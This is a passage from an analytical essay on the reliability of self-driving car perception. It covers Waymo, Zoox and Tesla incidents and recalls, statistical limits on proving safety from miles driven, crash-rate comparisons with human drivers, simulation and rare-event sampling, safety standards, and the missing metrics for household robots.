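Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and announced the recall two days later. Rivers reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Some press reports give 3,871, the figure from the June recall. Waymo describes the recall as a standard part of its approach to safety. For now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain (ODD) but does not fix the software problem.

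Waymo attributes the incidents to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may inadvertently enter a closed lane and keep driving. That description fits both a car that failed to detect the cones and one that detected but misjudged them.

The two freeway recalls bear on the dispute over whether engineers can list the cases in the long tail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that one name can cover many scenes. "Closed freeway lane" is one such name. Waymo knew the category, had examples from two states and released a fix for it, yet its cars mishandled more closures within months. The fix may have worked on closures like those in the spring and failed on ones marked differently. To find out, Waymo would have to compare the spring and autumn scenes and publish the number of closures its cars handled correctly.

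### Hand signals, floodwater and smoke

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo announced another, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers reports that its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to the Machine Record, Waymo had already deployed an update. The problem resembles Koopman's example of the construction worker with a stop sign, except that the officer has no sign. A car that moves off too early may have missed the gesture, mistaken it for a different one, or read it correctly but followed a green light instead. It is unclear from the recall description which of these happened.

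Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* presents the patrol car on the California freeway as a related problem. A police car weaving slowly across the lanes is easy to detect, but the driver behind has to infer that nobody may overtake it.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads in May 2026 has a clearer cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads a car may slow down but not stop after it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable. The software detected the floodwater, which can look like open road, but responded too weakly. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

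In the school bus, hand signal and floodwater cases, the car first stopped or slowed, then carried on when it should not have. A flashing light or a raised hand is a strong cue to stop, but deciding when it is safe and legal to move again takes more understanding, because the car has to track how the scene changes and determine which changes allow it to proceed.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Campbell's description doesn't make clear whether the cars mistook the smoke for a solid object, missed something behind it, or failed to infer that there was a fire ahead.

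### When the sensors have no clear view

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as they emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact.

No sensor on the car could have seen through the SUV, so what matters is whether the car should already have been going more slowly. It was school drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might take those as signs that a child could run out.

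NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system can detect when glare, fog or dust reduces visibility and respond appropriately. The system relies on cameras, and a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which the system was on and visibility was poor. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

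Fog hides objects by reducing their contrast with the background:

remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Suppose V is 100 metres. A car at 70 mph needs 96 metres to stop, and an obstacle that far away keeps only about 6% of its contrast. At 30 mph the car needs 23 metres, and an obstacle at that distance keeps half. A car with only cameras can therefore drive safely in fog if its software detects the fog and slows the car enough. If the software doesn't detect the fog, it may treat a faint grey shape as empty road.

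Other sensors fail under different conditions than cameras do. Radar works well in fog and dust. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it and glare affects it less than it affects a camera, but fog and smoke scatter its pulses. If a car has all three, at least one is more likely to detect the obstacle. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which one to use when their readings conflict.

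The four crashes don't settle this argument, because there is no count of how often Teslas drove safely through fog or glare and no comparison with similar cars that also had radar. The human drivers also failed to prevent the crashes. The crashes are still a reason not to rely on cameras alone unless the software can reliably tell when the cameras are obscured. But extra sensors would not have kept Waymo's cars behind the school buses, since those cars already had lidar and radar and had stopped.

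### What the cases have in common

The table sorts the cases by where the failure occurred, as far as the published accounts allow.

| Case | What failed |
|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Detected, but with changing labels that led to wrong predicted paths |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Recognised, but the car misjudged whether to keep waiting |
| Waymo, school bus, 12 January 2026 | Software unsure, and the remote assistant gave a wrong answer |
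| Waymo, child in Santa Monica | Hidden from view until the child ran out |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Signs not recognised, either missed or misread |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones | Construction zone not recognised, or outweighed by other hazards |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Detected, but the car slowed instead of stopping |
| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear |
| Waymo, hand signals | Unclear |
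| Zoox, smoke | Unclear |
| Tesla, glare, fog and dust | Under investigation when opened in 2024, possibly not detected |

Among the cases with a known cause, only the one with the hidden child was clearly a failure to detect the object at all. Most of the scenes involved things any driver expects to meet eventually, such as buses, cones, police officers and floods. The cars usually got a relation or a rule wrong, which detection scores don't measure. For example, they misjudged what a line of cones encloses or which of two duties takes precedence.

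However, these cases are not a fair sample of perception failures, because they overrepresent failures that people outside the company can see. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes them, and freeway closures have workers and police on site. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation because of a single media report. If a car mistakes a stroller for a bin but happens to miss it, nobody outside the company finds out. Simple detection failures could therefore be much more common than the table suggests, if they seldom lead to a crash or a ticket.

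Most entries in the table are Waymo's, partly because it has a large driverless fleet in public service. Its number of recalls therefore doesn't show that its cars have worse perception than its rivals' cars. Waymo also wrote the explanations in its recall filings, and outsiders lack the recordings needed to check them. A company may find it easier to admit that it set a priority wrongly, which an update can correct, than that its cars can't reliably recognise something.

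Recalls also tend to leave out the long tail. To file one, a company has to describe a defect that a group of vehicles shares, and it usually does so after several similar incidents. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in a year, of which 40 involve closed lanes and the other 60 are all different. The closed-lane failures will probably lead to a recall, but the other 60 may lead to none because no two of them look like the same defect.

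## How can anyone tell whether learned perception is reliable enough?

A fleet's driving record on public roads can show whether it injures fewer people than human drivers do, but not yet whether it kills fewer. The record also reveals little about kinds of failure that have not happened yet. Developers therefore add simulation, targeted tests and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

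### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. It may be safe, or it may have been lucky. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−λn)

When λn is 3, that chance is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

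NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives an estimated U.S. traffic death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025. A fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its own rate is no higher. NHTSA's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.99, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles.

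By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance required at the 2025 rate. But the rule of three applies only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. One death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles, and three deaths to about 700 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis because it includes rural roads and motorcycles.

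*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, used this reasoning to estimate how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. It used the rates for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
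| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles come from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. The standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, so estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that many occur in 8.8 billion miles. A lower death rate would require more miles for the same precision.

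Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need 53 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because a test that long would include about 100 deaths. It matters more for a car much safer than a human driver. If the car's death rate is 80% lower, Kalra and Paddock's bell-curve formula gives 177 million miles. That must be too low, because their no-failure formula gives 275 million miles even for a car with a perfect record.

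### A billion miles with two kinds of tail

The rule of three treats all failures alike. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) applies his argument about the variety of surprises to road testing, using two systems as an example. Each meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers test each for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
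| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average sightings of each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds the test finds | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix what they found | Far more, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

Both systems have about 1,000 surprises during the test, so their failure rates look identical. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the same ones keep recurring, but if there are 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the surprises are the only one of their kind in the test.

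Even the system with 100 kinds needs more testing after a billion miles, because the fixes have changed the software. To show that it now goes at least 100 million miles between surprises, engineers would have to drive it another 300 million miles without one.

Nobody knows which of the two systems a real robotaxi resembles more, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slides.

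### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles up to June 2026, regardless of fault. The intervals are calculated from the number of crashes implied by Waymo's figures, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
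|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |

The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The intervals for the other outcomes are based on larger counts, such as about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

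The human baseline comes from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. It makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything biases those comparisons against Waymo.

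The reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle in front.

These figures measure the safety of the whole service, not perception alone. A self-driving car could crash less often than human drivers even if it recognised objects less well, by keeping to the speed limit, eliminating drunk driving and requesting remote assistance. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's perception is good enough for the streets and speeds where the cars have driven, but it doesn't show how much the rest of the system contributes to safety.

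### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Their main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash, because companies had to tell NHTSA about any contact that caused damage, while people often don't report even serious crashes.

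The researchers read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that 25 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars clearly met this test and 39 might have. They counted all 64, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. This rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

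The result depends heavily on which Waymo crashes are counted. With only the 25 clear cases, the reduction would be 88%. With all 372, Waymo would appear to crash 83% more often than people, but that would compare every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. Teoh and colleagues took a cautious approach between these extremes, and their conclusion agrees with earlier studies that used other methods.

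The sample was too small to settle some important questions, such as whether Waymo cars crash with cyclists more often than human drivers do. The cars had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's newer and larger dataset shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

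The biggest disagreement is over San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the gap between cities may come from inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures for San Francisco imply a reduction of about 76%, still less than the 90% that Waymo reports.

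Much of that difference comes from the human baseline. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across the San Francisco urban area, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the dense streets where its cars drive, which are more dangerous than the suburbs. Against a baseline of 1.87, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be a 64% reduction. The weighting is reasonable in principle, because a car that drives downtown should be compared with people who drive there, but the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends on how accurate the weighting is.

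Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did and an empty car's airbags still deploy.

A car that crashes less often than human drivers isn't necessarily safe. The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Comparing a robotaxi with that average is a fair way to judge its effect on public health, but it sets a lower standard than comparing it with an alert, sober driver.

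No one can make a similar calculation for other robotaxi companies, because American companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

An average crash rate can be excellent while a fleet repeatedly fails in one situation. The overall rate is a weighted sum:

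overall rate = share of situation 1 × its rate + share of situation 2 × its rate + …

Suppose Waymo's cars met a certain kind of scene once every 100,000 miles, handled it wrongly one time in ten, and injured someone in one of every 20 mistakes. Over 271 million miles, they would make about 270 mistakes and injure people in about 14 crashes. Adding those 14 crashes to the actual record would raise the injury rate from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles and lower the reduction compared with human drivers from 82% to 81%.

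Many repeated mistakes don't affect the crash rate. For example, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin but hit no one. The crash-rate comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the incidents in 2026 when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes.

A rate per encounter is more informative for such cases, and the rule of three works for encounters as well as miles. A company needs 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that its car wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. A fleet that meets 1,500 stopped buses a week could collect those encounters in two weeks, but it would need 250 years for a scene it meets once a month.

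### New cities and new software

Moving to a new city changes how often a fleet meets each situation. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 20 in snow. If 0.1% of its driving is in snow, its overall rate is 0.52. In a city where 5% of its driving is in snow, the rate nearly triples to 1.48, although its cars drive as before. Waymo's five comparison areas get no appreciable snowfall. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, where snowfall is appreciable. It is also planning services in London and Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

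Early results from a new city are hard to interpret because they include few crashes. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes. The data were consistent with a rate anywhere from 88% below the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

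A crash rate of zero can be just as uncertain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, its true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. An average human driver would have a 15% chance of having no such crashes over the same distance. In Los Angeles, Waymo had none in 67 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15, and luck is an unlikely explanation.

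Software updates cause a similar problem. Waymo's record pools all the versions used since its driverless service began. If a version drives 16 million miles in a month without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes is 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human average of 0.21. By then the company may be ready to replace it. Pooling is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last, but the school bus fault came with an update.

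Waymo says it approves new software by testing each release against a set of acceptance criteria, and that it uses the crash record afterwards to check whether this process works. The record therefore supports a new release only indirectly, by showing that the approval process has worked well in the past.

### Testing scenarios

In a scenario test, engineers put the system in a specified situation, on a closed track or in simulation. They can repeat the test hundreds of times, varying the speed, lighting or pedestrian, and again after every update. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

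Passing a scenario test doesn't give a failure rate for the road unless engineers also know how often the scenario occurs and whether their variations match the real ones. The Chandler test is also limited because it uses crashes that people caused, and a machine may cause different ones, such as driving into floodwater that its software rated as a minor hazard.

Koopman objects to both closed courses and simulation because each "only tests things you have thought of". Testing this way assumes either that the list of scenarios is nearly complete or that a car that handles every scenario on the list will also handle the missing ones.

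### Making rare failures common

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its computation on scenes where nothing goes wrong. Rare-event sampling, also called importance sampling, simulates dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then corrects the results for that overrepresentation. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a version for cars, drones and robots in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

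Suppose a car follows another vehicle, and in one scene out of 10,000 the vehicle ahead brakes hard while the gap is short. The car crashes in 20% of those scenes and in no others, so its true crash rate is one in 50,000 scenes. Engineers who simulated 10,000 ordinary scenes would probably see no crash at all. With rare-event sampling, they proceed as follows:

1. They search for the dangerous region. DNV uses a statistical model that predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies and picks the next tests close to it.
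2. They draw 5,000 scenes from the dangerous region and 5,000 from ordinary driving.
3. They simulate all 10,000 scenes and see about 1,000 crashes.
4. They give each crash a weight, which is how likely the scene is in ordinary driving divided by how likely it was in the test. Here that is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.
5. They add up the weights and divide by the number of scenes: 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

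This estimate is accurate to within a few per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million scenes to do as well.

Now suppose the car also crashes whenever the vehicle ahead is carrying a mirror, and nobody has thought of mirrors. If one scene in 100,000 includes such a vehicle, the true crash rate is 50% higher than the estimate. Only the 5,000 ordinary scenes could reveal the problem, and there is a 95% chance that none of them includes a mirror. If they produce no unexpected crashes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/5,000 on the rate of such crashes, which is 30 times the estimated crash rate. The method is therefore no better than ordinary random testing for cases nobody has thought of. If the simulator can't produce mirrors, the method is worse, because no number of simulated scenes will reveal the problem.

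DNV reports that its approach gave tighter limits than ordinary simulation for a car's cruise control and for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. It says the approach requires a simulator that resembles the real system closely enough and engineers who know what normal operation looks like.

### Simulating mistakes instead of sensors

Simulating every lidar return and pixel is slow, and the results can differ from what real sensors record. A perception error model skips this step. It takes the true positions of everything in a simulated scene, adds the kinds of mistake that the real perception system makes, and passes the result to the planner:

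perceived scene = true scene + perception error

Engineers can fit a model of the perception system's errors to recordings in which they know the right answer. The model can then imitate those errors, such as missing distant or partly hidden pedestrians more often than close ones, or placing a truck slightly too far to the left. It runs quickly, so engineers can combine it with rare-event sampling to find out which mistakes lead to crashes.

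The errors have to follow a realistic pattern over time. Suppose a detector works ten times a second and misses a certain pedestrian 5% of the time. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian ten times in a row, or for a full second, would be about one in ten trillion. But whatever caused one miss, such as a dark coat against a dark van, usually persists. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row rises to about 2%, even though the detector's recall is still 95%.

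A perception error model can only reproduce errors like those in the recordings it was built from. If the recordings contain no person lying in the road, the model has to use the error rate for standing pedestrians, which may be far too low. This assumes that the real system makes no more errors on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, an assumption that is weakest in the long tail.

### What the standards ask for

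Traditional vehicle safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a detector has never learned to recognise a fallen motorcyclist.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazards, the developer improves the system or restricts where it operates. The developer also searches for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road testing, moves any it finds into the known group, and continues until there is evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't require developers to find every hazard, and each developer sets and justifies its own level of acceptable risk.

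UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Koopman was the standard's main technical contributor. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the developer must address or justify not addressing, and it calls for an independent assessment.

UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep checking the safety case after release. If the safety case includes the claim that the car waits for stopped school buses, each illegal pass is evidence against that claim, even if nobody gets hurt. For unknown hazards, the developer can predict how often new kinds of surprise will appear and then count them. A count well above the prediction would undermine the safety case long before the crash rate rose.

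Neither standard solves the problem shown by Koopman's two systems. A company could search carefully, find 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, and document the work well without making the car much safer. The standards help only if the company also counts new kinds of surprise and acts on the result. Outsiders usually can't check whether a company does this, because companies seldom publish their full safety cases.

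### What the law requires

Both standards are voluntary in the United States. Federal rules cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but they don't require a robotaxi to pass a driving test before it carries passengers. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and a 2025 amendment brought the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for human drivers.

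The order covers crashes but not near misses or traffic violations, so a school district's cameras were very important in the Austin case. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles driven too, broken down by month, location and whether a human driver was present, and they want NHTSA to keep one record for each crash. They had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents before they could begin their analysis, and they consider reading every description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

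States add their own rules. California requires permits from both its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the human average. It is also harder to quantify, because no agency counts the crashes and miles of careful drivers separately.

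### Robots have no miles

A mile means much the same for every car, so we can use miles to compare fleets with each other and with human drivers. Robots that handle objects have no such unit. Suppose a household robot grasps 200 objects a day and drops one in 1,000. Its maker could report a success rate of 99.9% per grasp, one drop every five days, or 82% of days without a drop. All three figures describe the same robot, and all three count a dropped cushion the same as a dropped kitchen knife.

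Human baselines for household tasks are missing too. Police and insurers have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody keeps similar records of how often people break plates while washing up. Most published success rates for robots come from companies' own trials, and each company decides what counts as a success.

Injury rates could reasonably be measured per hour of operation near people. To show that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company would need three million hours without such an injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take about a year to reach that total. But the result would apply only to that robot, its software and the kinds of home in the trial, and changing the gripper could make much of the evidence obsolete.

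Robots also have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports. American employers must report severe injuries at work, including those that robots cause, but they don't report how many hours the robots ran or how often one nearly hurt someone. When a household robot scorches a pan or drops a glass near a toddler, no one outside the home finds out unless the owner complains to the manufacturer.

Rare-event sampling could in principle make up for some of the missing experience, since a simulator can produce thousands of cluttered kitchens. But the correction in step 4 requires knowing how often each scene occurs in ordinary use. Car companies can estimate this from millions of miles of recordings. For kitchens, no one has measured how often a glass stands behind a kettle, or how often a child reaches for the glass just as the robot does.
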